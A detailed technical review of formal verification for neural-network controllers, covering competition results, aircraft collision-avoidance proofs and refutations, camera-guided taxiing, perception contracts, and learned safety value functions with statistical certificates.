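ARCH-COMP is an annual "friendly competition" for software that verifies systems with continuous motion. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents the 2026 results for neural network controllers. Four tools ran on the same server, each on some or all of 12 benchmarks, and the organizers chose not to rank them. No controller had more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers.

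CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, uses polynomial zonotopes, which can have curved boundaries. CROWN-Reach, from the University of Illinois, combines CROWN's linear bounds with Taylor models. JuliaReach, an open-source project by researchers in several countries, uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant. Immrax, from Georgia Tech, uses intervals and polytopes, which have flat faces.

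| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | proved, 3.2 s | proved, 2.9 s | proved, 0.1 s | proved, 0.5 s |
| Airplane | refuted, 6.8 s | refuted, 6.1 s | no result | refuted, 1.9 s |
| Quadrotor | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | no result | undecided, 9.5 s |
| Spacecraft docking | undecided, 95 s | no result | no result | undecided, 7.5 s |

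The airplane controller is supposed to limit the aircraft's sideways drift and keep its three orientation angles within one radian for two seconds. A single run that breaks these limits is enough to show that the controller fails. When JuliaReach's team started the airplane from the highest allowed value of every variable, it drifted out of bounds within 0.7 seconds. CORA and JuliaReach also enclose this run in a computed set, so errors in the simulation cannot explain the failure.

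The quadrotor has 12 state variables. It starts with each position coordinate within 0.4 metres of a reference point and each velocity component up to 0.4 metres per second, and it has to climb to a height of about one metre and stay there. CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach could neither prove nor disprove this for the full starting set, and succeeded only after its team made each of the six uncertain starting ranges a hundred times narrower, reducing the set to a trillionth of its original volume.

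No tool verified the docking benchmark, although the controller appears to work in simulation. The spacecraft's speed has to stay below a limit that rises with its distance from the target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failure to the nonlinear form of this limit, but the narrow margin at the start may also contribute. The fastest allowed starting speed is 0.396 metres per second and the limit at the nearest starting point is 0.403, so an over-approximation of about 2 per cent is enough to make the proof fail almost immediately. JuliaReach did complete the proof when its team halved the range of starting velocities.

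Frequent control steps are another obstacle. In one benchmark, a controller must balance a pole on a moving cart for ten seconds, acting every 0.02 seconds. Each of the 500 steps can add error. Only CORA produced a proof, after its team reduced each of the four starting ranges to 40 per cent of its original width.

How developers train a network can matter as much as the choice of verification tool. In a robot navigation benchmark, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller trained with standard reinforcement learning and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. JuliaReach could verify only the second controller. Shen and Chou similarly penalize large reachable sets during training. Their networks performed almost as well on the task as ordinary ones and had much smaller computed reachable sets.

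Sasaki and colleagues found that the tools could solve almost the same set of problems as in 2025. The main improvement was in JuliaReach's speed. For example, its time for a double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14.

### What the benchmark vehicles leave out

The cruise control result sounds closest to real driving. The controlled car follows a lead car at about 30 metres per second, 79 to 100 metres behind, and must keep a distance of at least 10 metres plus however far it travels in 1.4 seconds. The lead car then brakes, and the tools check whether the controlled car keeps that distance for the next five seconds.

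However, the lead car always follows the same braking command, −2 m/s², which is about a quarter of the deceleration a car can reach in an emergency. The proof covers many starting positions, but it does not cover a lead driver who brakes harder, or who brakes, releases and brakes again.

The test is also easy to pass, although all four tools' proofs are valid. Under the benchmark's equations, a car that ignored the lead car and held a steady 30.2 metres per second would still be about 67 metres behind it when the analysis ends after five seconds, and the required distance is just over 52 metres. The car would break the rule about a second and a half later.

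The airplane model is less realistic. Its mass, moments of inertia and gravity all equal 1. The controller sets the forces and turning moments directly, the model treats aerodynamic forces as part of those commands, and there is no wind. The refutation is sound for these equations but has little bearing on any real aircraft. The quadrotor model has more realistic physical constants, but it also leaves out wind.

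Apart from the pilot's choices in an aircraft collision benchmark, the only explicit disturbance in the set is in the unicycle, a simple model of a car driving to a target. It changes the car's acceleration by at most 0.0001. In metres and seconds, that can change the speed by at most a millimetre per second over the ten-second run, and the position by about five millimetres, far less than a real car's disturbances would. JuliaReach's team also modelled the disturbance as an unknown constant, so its proof does not cover one that varies during the run. This hardly matters for a disturbance this small, but the same simplification could hide a serious danger from a gusty crosswind.

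These simplifications are reasonable for comparing software in a competition, but they mean that solved benchmarks provide no evidence about whether a tool could still prove anything useful under a realistic disturbance bound.

### One pendulum, two verdicts

In the single pendulum problem, the verification result can depend heavily on a detail of the model. The pendulum starts between 1 and 1.175 radians from upright, and the controller must keep it within 1 radian of upright from 0.5 to 1 second. In the official version, the network receives the state every 0.05 seconds and holds its command constant in between. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved that the controller succeeds.

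Immrax supports only continuous feedback, in which the command changes at every instant. It showed that the same controller fails under this feedback, because a run from the upper corner of the starting set is still outside the limit at half a second. Both verdicts are correct because they concern different closed loops.

Continuous feedback works slightly worse here even though it reacts without delay, probably because a held command was computed when the pendulum was further out and so pushes back a little harder. Onboard computers hold their commands, so the sampled version is the relevant one. Still, engineers should be wary of a margin so small that a timing difference of at most 0.05 seconds can eliminate it. Immrax's fast time on cruise control also comes from the continuous version, so it is not strictly comparable with the others.

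The results are less clear for a benchmark on controlling the attitude of a rotating body. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that the body avoids an unsafe region. Sasaki and colleagues report in their results table that immrax refuted this property, but in the text that it verified it. The benchmark's description may have added to the confusion, since it first states that the body should avoid the region and then gives the aim as showing that this specification "does not hold". The 2025 abstract, in EasyChair's *ARCH25* (2025), mentions disparities between immrax and the other tools on both benchmarks, but not which verdict immrax gave. Someone would have to rerun immrax before an assurance case could rely on its result.

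### Larger networks and rounded numbers

Tools can analyse much larger networks when there is no plant. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest whose problems concern a network's outputs over a given set of inputs, with networks of up to 138 million parameters. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines CROWN-style bounds with repeated splitting, and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The contrast with ARCH-COMP's thousand neurons suggests that network size is not the only obstacle in a closed loop. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the repeated interaction between network and plant is another.

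VNN-COMP also provides evidence about the verifiers' reliability. The organizers counted answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and found one from α,β-CROWN, 94 from NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, and 955 from Agate, an early-stage tool whose developer found a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, had no listed errors.

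A wrong claim that a network is unsafe is fairly easy to expose by running the supposed counterexample, but a wrong claim of safety is harder to catch. The organizers' long-term goal is to require tools to produce a proof with each claim of safety. Until then, an assurance case that relies on a verifier also needs evidence that the verifier is correct.

Even a verifier without bugs may overlook rounding differences between processors, because many verification methods assume exact real numbers. These differences are not always tiny. In standard 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, while doing the subtraction first gives 1.

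To allow for rounding, earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance. One tool could therefore prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must meet the specification exactly. If its output meets the specification only to within 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the result no longer counts against tools that proved the property. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that some borderline cases still depend on the software that runs the network.

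Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that this gap can be exploited. They built networks that detect the precision or order of the arithmetic and change their behaviour in response, and these networks misled every verifier they tested. A sum like the one above could serve as the detector, since it gives 0 on one machine and 1 on another. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network, but an untrusted supplier could build one deliberately. For most controllers, the practical concern is small rounding differences near a safety limit. Szász and colleagues also argue that guaranteeing the rounded output is computationally much harder than guaranteeing the exact one.

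### Seventy-two dimensions

Shen and Chou's largest example has 72 state variables, compared with 12 for the competition's quadrotor. It models six quadrotors, with 12 variables each, that fly in different directions while a spring-like force pulls each towards the centre of the group. The calculation covered two seconds of flight in 100 steps and took 0.2 seconds on one graphics processor. The Hamilton-Jacobi method could not handle this problem, because even a grid with just two points per variable would have about 4.7 × 10²¹ points, too many to store.

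The computed sets were also fairly tight. In the position variables, they were on average 1.37 times as wide as the spread of 100,000 simulated flights. They probably exceed the true reachable range by less than that, since simulations can miss the extremes.

This speed depends on simplifying the sets. Each Taylor model keeps only linear terms and a restricted kind of quadratic term, so its size grows with the square of the number of variables, and a graphics processor can handle it as ordinary matrices. The number of variables alone is a poor measure of difficulty, since Everett and colleagues had already analysed a system with 270 state variables in 2021, using a method designed mainly for linear plants.

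The guarantee assumes that uncertainty takes the form of a bounded error in the starting state, here 0.05 in each position and velocity variable. Unlike the lane-keeping example, the method does not add a new gust at every step. The equations of motion must also be smooth and match the real aircraft. In some of the paper's other experiments, a learned model replaces these equations. The guarantee then applies to that model, and Shen and Chou suggest adding calibrated bounds on its error. The method still has difficulty with sudden contact, such as a wheel touching a runway.

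Longer flights are also a problem, even for a single quadrotor with a neural network controller. Over the basic horizon, the computed set typically had 1.9 times the volume of the sampled one. Over a horizon five times as long, the ratio was 18.6, and splitting the starting set into eight pieces reduced it to 6.2. These figures exclude runs in which the computed set became infinite, which were 42 per cent of all runs without splitting and 24 per cent with it.

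## Verified and refuted aircraft controllers: collision avoidance and camera-guided taxiing

ACAS Xu is the drone version of the ACAS X collision avoidance family. Once a second, it either advises a turn or reports that the aircraft is clear of conflict. The neural version of an early prototype replaces lookup tables of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 small networks that take up about 3 megabytes (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, 2020). There is one network for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values for the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

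The system is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Verification studies often shorten the term to "collision".

### Why correct answers were not enough

The first proofs about these networks covered only single outputs. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, quote a typical property, which is that the network commands a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, call such properties "sanity checks". Two aircraft can still collide when a network passes them all, because the turn may be too slow or the network may reverse it a second later.

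Julian and Kochenderfer's *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) analyzes the networks and the aircraft's motion together, as a closed loop. Some ACAS X systems were not public, so Julian and Kochenderfer built VerticalCAS, an open-source system loosely based on an early ACAS X prototype. It advises the pilot of one aircraft, the ownship, to climb or descend. Its nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory, take in the intruder's relative altitude, the ownship's climb rate and the time τ, in seconds, until the aircraft lose horizontal separation.

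Julian and Kochenderfer divided the possible encounters into 3.65 million cells and used a network verifier, Reluplex, to find every advisory the networks could give in each cell. This took 175 processor-hours. They then started from every cell at τ = 40 seconds, marked all the cells the aircraft could reach one second later under any of those advisories and any allowed pilot response, and repeated this until τ = 0. No cell reachable at τ = 0 had the aircraft within 100 feet of each other vertically, so no collision is possible in the model.

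The proof assumes that the intruder flies level, the measurements are exact and the pilot follows advisories immediately. Under an ordinary advisory, the pilot accelerates up or down at g/4 to g/3, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 32.2 ft/s². When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed accelerations of up to g/2, the reachable set overlapped the collision zone and the proof failed.

The proof also failed when the pilot could react up to three seconds late. If the ownship is slightly below the intruder and the system tells the pilot to descend, a late pilot may still be climbing and end up above the intruder. The system then switches its advice to "climb", but the pilot begins to follow the old instruction to descend, and the cycle repeats. Limiting the system to one reversal restored the proof.

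*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) uses a probabilistic model of aircraft motion for VerticalCAS instead of hard limits on the pilot, so its guarantees depend on the probabilities in that model.

### One descent, two pilots

VerticalCAS is also one of the 12 benchmarks in the 2026 competition that Sasaki and colleagues report. The intruder starts 129 to 133 feet below the ownship, which is descending at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 feet per second. At each of the next ten one-second steps, the aircraft must be more than 100 feet apart vertically, whichever acceleration the pilot chooses. For an ordinary advisory, the pilot can choose g/4, 7g/24 or g/3.

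Some tools cannot efficiently follow every acceleration the pilot might choose, so the organizers let them fix a rule for the choice. One rule always picks the middle acceleration, and the other, called "worst", always picks the one that brings the ownship closer to the intruder. CORA and CROWN-Reach tried both rules, and JuliaReach tried only the first. The tools verified the slowest descent and refuted the two fastest under every rule they tried. At 22.5 feet per second, they verified the system with the middle rule and refuted it with the "worst" rule.

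The arithmetic behind the split verdict is short. Let G be the vertical gap in feet, v the descent rate and a the pilot's upward acceleration. One second later the gap is G − v + a/2 and the descent rate is v − a. If the networks ask the pilot to climb, or at least to stop descending, at every step, an ownship that starts 129 feet above the intruder gets these gaps:

| Time | Middle choice, 7g/24 | Gentlest choice, g/4 |
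|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 129 ft | 129 ft |
| 1 s | 111.2 ft | 110.5 ft |
| 2 s | 102.8 ft | 100.1 ft |
| 3 s | 103.8 ft | 97.7 ft |

The same assumption about the advisories also reproduces the verdicts for the other three descent rates. The two pilots' accelerations differ by only 1.3 ft/s², about 4 per cent of g. The pilot's choice of acceleration is the disturbance in this benchmark, and a small change in its bound reverses the verdict.

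The refutation is compatible with the 2019 proof because the two cover different times. The proof concerns the moment when horizontal separation runs out, whereas the benchmark starts at τ = 25 and stops ten seconds later, 15 seconds before that moment. An ownship 97.7 feet above the intruder breaks the benchmark's rule but is not yet in a near mid-air collision. The competition report also mistakenly gives the advised climb rates in feet per second instead of feet per minute, and its equation wrongly makes τ increase instead of decrease.

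The refutations remain valid, but the positive results establish less than the specification requires, because the specification covers every possible choice. Choosing among three options each second for ten seconds allows up to 59,049 sequences, and each rule follows only one of them from any given start.

Always picking the acceleration that closes the gap fastest is not a safe shortcut, because the pilot's choice changes the networks' inputs and so can change the next advisory. It would be safe if the advisories were fixed in advance and the ownship stayed above the intruder, since a gentler pull would then leave the ownship lower, and descending faster or climbing more slowly, at every later step.

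One example is the descent at 19.5 feet per second, which the tools verified under both rules. After two seconds of the gentlest pull, the gap is 106 feet and the networks may well keep advising a climb. Two seconds of the strongest pull give a gap of 111 feet, and the ownship has just started to climb. If the networks then report clear of conflict for three seconds, the pilot may accelerate downward at g/8, and the gap at the fifth second is 99 feet. This sequence is hypothetical, but the step-by-step rule would miss it because the rule never allows the stronger pull it requires. Computing a value function avoids the problem by selecting each disturbance for its effect on the whole encounter.

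### Proofs and collisions for drones

Julian and Kochenderfer's other 2019 paper, *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, extends the method to turns. Its HorizontalCAS, inspired by ACAS Xu, fixes the ownship's speed at 200 feet per second and the intruder's at 185. In the model, a strong turn can be 2 to 4 degrees per second, and the intruder can turn at up to 1 degree per second. The paper reports proofs of safety for both the vertical and horizontal systems, and shows how to include pilot delay and sensor error.

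Clavière and colleagues object that this approach checks for collisions only at separate instants. They analysed five of the ACAS Xu networks in continuous time, for two aircraft at the same altitude. The ownship flies at 700 feet per second, and the intruder flies in a straight line at 600. They assumed that the sensors are exact and that the ownship turns at precisely the advised rate, but they allowed the controller a full second to compute each command.

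An encounter begins when the intruder comes within 8,000 feet. Clavière and colleagues divided the possible positions and headings at that moment into 198,764 boxes. They split each difficult box into eight smaller ones, then split any that were still difficult into eight again. In about 12 days of computing, they proved safety for 90.3 per cent of the starting states, but for only about 75 per cent of those in which the intruder approached from the front left or front right.

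The remaining 9.7 per cent is unresolved, and over-approximation may account for much of it. In some of those encounters, a collision may also be unavoidable. Two aircraft meeting head-on at these speeds close 8,000 feet in about six seconds, which leaves little time for a turn of 3 degrees per second to take effect.

Bak and Tran tried to determine whether the controller is safe over its whole operating range. The ownship can fly at 100 to 1,200 feet per second, the intruder at up to 1,200, and the system switches on when they are 60,760 feet apart. Their other assumptions make the controller's task easier. Both aircraft keep a constant speed, the intruder flies straight, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship follows each advisory exactly and immediately. Real conditions would be harder, so the controller should at least be safe under these.

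Their method works backward from collisions, keeping the networks fixed as the controller. It also adds a step that rounds the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid before a network runs. The first attempt divides all possible collisions into 1,267,200 small sets. With a fixed turn rate, the motion over one second is linear, so the method can reverse it exactly to find where the aircraft must have been a second earlier.

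The resulting set touches a limited number of grid cells. The method runs the networks on each cell, keeps only those in which they would have commanded that turn, and then goes back another second. If every backward path runs out of cells, the rounded system is safe. If a path reaches back beyond 60,760 feet, the rounded system can collide, and Bak and Tran replay the encounter on the original networks, without rounding, to check whether the collision still happens.

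Bak and Tran usually found a real collision in less than a minute. In one case, a slow ownship begins to turn as soon as the intruder comes into range but cannot get out of the way in time. A more worrying case is a chase from behind, in which the ownship is already moving away from the intruder's path and the network turns it back into that path. In another case, the command flips from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Both angles describe the same direction, but the network receives them as inputs at opposite ends of the range. Bak and Tran consider the jump a likely cause.

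Random simulation rarely finds such cases. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million encounters at equal altitude, and about 17 in every 1.5 million ended in a collision. Nearly all the collisions involved a fast intruder and a slow ownship. The fastest ownship to collide was flying at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision with the ownship at 882 feet per second. For aircraft at different altitudes, collisions averaged only 0.07 per 1.5 million runs.

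Bak and Tran used the same method to prove the rounded ACAS Xu system safe in about a minute, with the speeds fixed at HorizontalCAS's 200 and 185 feet per second. With the intruder's full speed range, they could prove it safe only for ownship speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. Even 1,000 feet per second is about 680 miles per hour, faster than airliners normally cruise. At an ownship speed of 964 feet per second, the original networks allowed a collision.

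These proofs cover only the version with rounding, so an aircraft would have to use that version. They also check the separation only once a second, although two aircraft approaching head-on, each flying at 1,200 feet per second, close 2,400 feet in that time, more than twice the width of the collision zone. Bak and Tran note that enlarging the sets could extend the analysis to continuous time.

| Study | Ownship and pilot | Sensors | Intruder | Outcome |
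|---|---|---|---|---|
| Julian and Kochenderfer, VerticalCAS | obeys at once, within a range of accelerations | exact | flies level | proved; proof fails with a three-second delay |
| Julian and Kochenderfer, HorizontalCAS | 200 ft/s, range of turn rates | error can be included | 185 ft/s, can turn slowly | proved |
| Clavière and colleagues, ACAS Xu | 700 ft/s, exact turns, one second to compute | exact | 600 ft/s, straight | proved for 90.3% of starts |
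| Bak and Tran, ACAS Xu | 100–1,200 ft/s, exact and immediate turns | exact | up to 1,200 ft/s, straight | refuted |

The refutation applies to an early prototype and provides little evidence about later versions of ACAS Xu. It also does not show that compression caused the collisions, since the original table might have given the same advice. Engineers had evaluated the system by comparing the number of near mid-air collisions with and without it across many simulated encounters. A system can reduce that number and still cause some collisions that would not otherwise have happened, as the chase from behind shows.

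### Putting a camera in the loop

All these controllers receive numbers such as distance and heading, but TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system, estimates an aircraft's position from camera images so the system can follow the centreline of a taxiway. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) analysed a network of this kind for a Cessna 208B taxiing along a runway at 5 metres per second with a camera on its right wing.

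The network estimates the distance p from the centreline, in metres, and the heading error θ, in degrees. A simple rule then sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ degrees, so misjudging the position by one metre changes the steering by 0.74 degrees. The plant has only two state variables.

Camera-guided taxiing is hard to verify because the controller's input is an image. After cropping and shrinking, the image has 8 × 16 pixels, so the network has 128 inputs. Splitting the range of each input into just two would give about 3 × 10³⁸ boxes. Most of those boxes contain no image that resembles a runway, and no formula identifies the boxes that do. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) noted that there was still no established method for modelling the range of images a system might meet in the real world.

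Katz and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) to supply the images. A GAN pairs a generator, which produces images, with a discriminator, which is trained to distinguish them from the training images. Here the generator receives the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent other variation, such as where the dashes of the centreline fall. Most verification tools can't handle the kind of generator that works best, so the researchers trained a smaller, simpler network to imitate it.

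Katz and colleagues then connected the generator's output to the controller's input. The combined network takes in four numbers and produces a steering command, so they could analyse it with the usual closed-loop methods. They divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells and bounded the steering in each one. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any position on it if the heading error is reasonably small. It gets close to the centre within 16 seconds and stays there if its initial heading is within 10 degrees of straight. The result was inconclusive for aircraft near the edge and pointing outward, which probably have no time to turn.

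The proof covers every image the generator can produce, but a real image may not be one of them. For a given position and heading, only two of the generator's inputs can still vary, so its images form a two-dimensional surface in a 128-dimensional space. Katz and colleagues therefore measured how far each of their 10,000 training images lay from the nearest generated one. They found mostly small distances but expected hardly any exact matches, so the proof may not strictly cover even the training images. Extending the proof to those images would require a bound on how much the steering can change over those distances. Katz and colleagues leave the combination of generated images and pixel noise to future work.

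They also narrowed the range of the two extra numbers from ±1 to ±0.8, because the generator often produced flawed images near the limits. The proof therefore left out 36 per cent of the combinations, but the generator matched the training images almost as well as before. The training images came from a flight simulator and showed a single 200-metre stretch of runway. They left other weather and times of day for later work.

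Another option is to model the geometry explicitly instead of learning it. In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) build a mapping from states to images and bound its output, even when the geometric changes to the image are uncertain. This gives sound reachable sets on benchmark control tasks, but it doesn't show that real camera images, with their glare and skid marks, lie within the mapping's bounds.

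### A contract for the perception system

An analyst can also leave the images out of the proof and calculate how large the perception error can be before the vehicle becomes unsafe. For example, the lane-keeping car must stay within 42 cm of the centre. At each step, its controller halves the offset and gusts push the car by up to 20 cm. If the camera system misreads the offset by up to e cm, the correction is wrong by up to e/2 cm, and the car can drift up to 40 + e cm from the centre. The camera error must therefore stay below 2 cm. Wind and perception error use up the same safety margin, so if gusts never exceeded 10 cm, the limit would rise to 22 cm.

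Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues developed this approach in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) for a lane-keeping vehicle and a farm robot that follows rows of corn. They ran the real perception network in a simulator and fitted a simple formula for its typical reading in each part of the state space. They then constructed the largest set of errors around that reading that still keeps the vehicle safe, and used software to prove the closed loop safe for every reading in the set.

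Hsieh and colleagues measured how often the real network's readings stay inside the set, but did not prove that they always do. Under some conditions more than 90 per cent of the readings were inside, but in parts of the state space the match was poor. A reading outside the set doesn't necessarily cause a crash, but the proof no longer applies. Even 90 per cent is low, because the proof needs every reading to be inside the set. At that rate, if errors were independent, ten readings in a row would all be inside only about 35 per cent of the time.

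Sayan Mitra, one of the researchers behind this work, calls such an error limit a perception contract. An undated Nautilus article, republished from a Quanta blog and citing figures from August 2023, compares it to knowing that a speedometer is never off by more than 5 miles per hour, so a driver who keeps the needle 5 below the limit will not speed. According to the article, the aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing the guarantees for landing a drone on an aircraft carrier. Boeing had seen better runway alignment in simulations and planned to try the method while landing an experimental aircraft.

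The contract is harder to establish for landing, because someone has to determine how much fog, rain or glare the perception system can tolerate. In the same article, Dragos Margineantu of Boeing says a major challenge is determining the uncertainty in the team's own estimates, which the speedometer comparison assumes is correctly known to be 5 miles per hour.

### Probabilities and simpler stand-ins

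*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) estimates how often TaxiNet makes each mistake instead of setting a limit on the error. The method divides position and heading into a few classes, runs the network on 11,108 test images, and records the results in a confusion matrix, a table of how often the network reports each class for each true class. These frequencies replace the camera and the network in a model of the closed loop, which can be used to calculate the probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centreline.

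That probability depends on the test images being independent and representative samples of the ones the aircraft will see. Mistakes that persist are a particular problem, because the model draws a new reading from the table independently at every step. Suppose the network misreads one image in 200 and the aircraft leaves the taxiway only after three misreadings in a row. The chance of three in a row is one in 8 million if the mistakes are independent, but it can be close to one in 200 if they are caused by low sun shining into the camera for several seconds.

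*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) deals with part of this problem by separating Boeing's images into bright and dark ones and giving each group its own table of mistakes. The earlier analysis pooled the images, as if the lighting could change at random from one moment to the next. Separate tables let the analysis keep the lighting dark along a dark stretch of taxiway. Glare, rain and worn paint would each need a separate table too, with enough images to estimate the frequencies in it.

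In *Bridging Dimensions*, Ruchkin and Geng replace the whole image-based controller with four to ten small networks trained to imitate it using only the vehicle's state. They compute reachable sets for these networks, then widen the sets by a statistical bound on the difference between the networks' runs and the original controller's.

In tests, at least 95 per cent of this method's "safe" verdicts were correct. It sometimes failed to verify safe cases, because the stand-in imitated the controller badly or the widened sets became too large. The tests used a car on a hill, a pole on a cart and a pendulum, not TaxiNet. They also needed many matched runs, in which the original controller and the stand-in start from the same state. These are easy to produce in a simulator but expensive with an aircraft, and the statistical bound does not cover lighting or scenery that the runs did not sample.

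*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) builds a perception model from sample runs, derives a safety guarantee from the model, and then uses data from the place of deployment to check whether the guarantee still holds in the new surroundings. The check runs offline, and the method assumes that the conditions at each moment are drawn from a single unknown distribution, so it still needs data from every kind of weather in which the aircraft will taxi.

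## Learned safety functions and their statistical guarantees

A grid for the value function becomes too large beyond a few state variables. A common quadrotor model has 13, so a grid with 51 points per variable would have about 1.6 × 10²² points. Researchers therefore train a neural network to approximate the value function. This network takes a state and the time remaining and returns a safety margin. It is separate from the learned controller, although its gradient can also be used to compute a control input.

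### Training a network on the equation

The best-known method is DeepReach, which Bansal and Tomlin published in 2021. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes its training procedure, which draws random states and times, computes the slopes of the network's output there, and inserts them into the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation. An exact solution would give zero, so the procedure adjusts the network's weights to reduce any error, called the residual. Training needs no solved examples. The margin at the end of the horizon, l(x), is already known, and a later version of DeepReach builds it in by setting V = l(x) + τN(x, τ), where τ is the time remaining and N is the network's output.

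In the braking car example, an error left after training can be dangerous or merely overcautious, depending on its direction. For D = 1, the exact value function is s − v²/10, where s is the gap and v the speed. Suppose training ends with s − v²/11 instead. Under full braking and the worst push, this function falls at a rate of v/11 when it should stay constant, so it overstates the margin. At 20 m/s it places the boundary of the unsafe set at 36.4 metres, but the car needs 40. The opposite error, s − v²/9, places the boundary at 44.4 metres, which is safe but leaves a larger gap than necessary. DeepReach penalizes errors in both directions equally.

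A second approach comes from reinforcement learning. In *Certifiable Deep Learning for Reachability Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2024) train three networks together. The first outputs a control, the second takes that control as input and outputs a disturbance, and the third estimates the resulting margin. Training adjusts the first network to raise the estimate, the second to lower it, and the third to make its estimates consistent from one step to the next. ISAACS (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2023) also trains a control policy against a disturbance policy.

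This kind of training is often unstable. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, explain that each network has to adapt to others that are still changing, so errors can build up over long horizons. For each component of the control and the disturbance, their method tries the two extreme values and compares the margins that the current value function gives for the next state. It then trains the policies to copy the better choice for each side, rather than training them against each other. It also works backward from the end of the horizon in short windows, fixing each window before moving to the earlier one.

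### How far off the results can be

Givens and colleagues compared DeepReach with a grid solution for two aircraft, one pursuing the other. With three state variables, DeepReach labelled 0.2 per cent of the unsafe states as safe. When they described the same pursuit with six variables, the position and heading of each aircraft, the figure rose to 1.2 per cent.

Errors can be much larger on harder problems. Feng and colleagues tested several methods on a 13-variable quadrotor that has to fly through a gate. ISAACS labelled 68 per cent of the state space as safe, but none of the test runs under its control succeeded. Their own new method labelled 3.7 per cent as safe, which is plausible because the quadrotor breaks its speed limits from most random starting states whatever it does. Feng and colleagues are competitors of the ISAACS team, but they used the published ISAACS code and tuned it.

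Li and colleagues found a similar problem in their own results. In their drone-racing task, which has 12 state variables, one drone must overtake another and fly through a gate. Of the runs that started from states the value function labelled as successful, 11 per cent failed, even though the disturbances were random rather than adversarial.

A learned value function V can have a low training error and still misclassify some states, because that error is an average over the sampled states. The sign of V determines whether a state counts as safe, so even a small error can misclassify a state near the boundary, where V is close to zero. The set of states that V labels safe is therefore unproven until someone checks it.

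### Counting successful runs

The most common check is to simulate the closed loop from random states in the learned safe set and count the failures. Each simulated run is called a rollout. The arithmetic is the same as for failure-free test miles. If at least a share ε of the states in the set lead to failure, N independent rollouts all succeed with probability at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. To bring this below a small number β, the analyst needs

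N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε).

If none of the randomly sampled rollouts fails, the analyst can state with confidence 1 − β that the share of cases that fail is below ε. This kind of guarantee is called a statistical certificate.

| Failure share ε | Rollouts for β = 10⁻³ | Rollouts for β = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 688 | 1,375 |
| 0.001 | 6,905 | 13,809 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 6.9 million | 13.8 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 6.9 billion | 13.8 billion |

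Increasing the confidence by reducing β from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of rollouts, whereas reducing ε by the same factor multiplies it by a thousand.

*Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability* (Muenprasitivej and Aksaray, 2026) uses a general version of the formula that allows for some failures. For ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻⁶, a single failure raises the number of rollouts required from 13,809 to about 16,700. If too many rollouts fail, the analyst can shrink the set by accepting only states with a larger computed margin, then test the smaller set. Lin and Bansal developed this kind of check for learned value functions in papers from 2023 and 2024.

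Testing many thresholds until one passes increases the chance that one passes by luck. Muenprasitivej and Aksaray tested 41 thresholds with 15,000 rollouts each and divided β by 41 to keep the chance of any false certificate below one in a million.

Feng and colleagues applied Lin and Bansal's check with ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻¹⁰. For the quadrotor, it certified a set covering 3.65 per cent of the state space, nearly everything their value function had labelled safe. It could not certify any part of the set from ISAACS or a recent version of DeepReach.

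Conformal prediction, a related method, ranks rollouts instead of counting failures. The analyst scores each rollout by how badly it broke the rules. If a new rollout comes from the same source as 1,000 earlier ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the ranking, so the chance that it scores worse than all the others is at most 1 in 1,001.

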